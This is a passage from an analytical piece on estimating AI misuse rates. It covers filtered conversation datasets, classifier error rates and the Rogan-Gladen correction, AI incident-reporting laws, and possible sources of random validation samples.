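Another dataset leaves out misuse by design. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an academic study carried out with Anthropic, analyses about 250,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic had first removed the fewer than 5 percent that it identified as breaking its usage policies. An outside researcher who read a random sample of the remaining conversations would find only misuse that Anthropic had missed, and couldn't tell how much it had caught or how many conversations it had removed by mistake. Because both kinds of error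 affect the 5 percent figure, it isn't an estimate of misuse either.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Of these laws, it comes closest to requiring the numbers that a correction needs. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the Act, from May to December 2025. Anthropic says that it uses image matching and classifiers built from Claude models, and that the required format doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

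An error rate is useful only if readers know what it is a share of. For the classifier in the running example, the error rate could be 1 percent (the share of all conversations labelled wrongly), 92 percent (the share of flags that are wrong) or 10 percent (the share of misuse it misses). The Rogan–Gladen formula needs both sensitivity and specificity. If a company published only the 1 percent and its flagged share of 1.089 percent, the true misuse rate could be anywhere from 0.08 percent, if all the errors were false flags, to 2.1 percent, if they were all misses. Sensitivity and specificity would also have to come from the same features and the same period as the flags.

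California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues point out that these laws apply to only a handful of developers, cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and don't require the reports to be public. The EU's AI Act imposes a broader duty to report serious incidents but doesn't require the authorities to combine or publish the reports.

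Reports of this kind contain only cases that a developer noticed and judged serious enough to report. They include no ordinary conversations, so researchers can't use them to measure specificity.

These reports could still be useful to the regulators who receive them. A regulator with 20 confirmed incidents could look them up in the AI Incident Database, and finding five would suggest that the database records about a quarter of such incidents. The estimate would be too high if companies were more likely to report incidents that journalists had already found. A developer could also run the conversations behind its own reported incidents through its classifier to see how many the classifier catches, but it would have to exclude any incidents the classifier had helped find.

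### Where a usable validation sample could come from

The OECD could fairly easily have people read a random sample of the roughly 1,000 AI-related events its monitor already collects each day, including those its models reject. Since only about one in 100 events becomes an entry, the OECD should sample accepted events at a higher rate and weight the results to account for this. The corrected count would be clearly defined, though it would cover only incidents that appear in Event Registry's AI news.

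Outside researchers can collect conversations by recruiting their own users. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyses 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from 73,852 people in the United States who agreed to share a year of their chats. A language model labelled the conversations by subject, so people could check a random sample of the labels and correct estimates such as the share of conversations about health. The corrected estimates would apply only to this panel, and other users may differ. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) raises a similar problem in economics, where estimates of occupations' exposure to AI based on a platform's conversations depend on which workers use that platform.

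Such a panel is a poor source of data on misuse. Someone planning a fraud is unlikely to volunteer their conversations to a university, and correcting the labels on the volunteered conversations wouldn't make up for the missing ones. Only the developer has the unfiltered log. To get a corrected misuse rate, a regulator would have to require the developer to let independent readers draw a random sample from that log, including conversations its classifiers didn't flag, and to publish how many they read and what they found.
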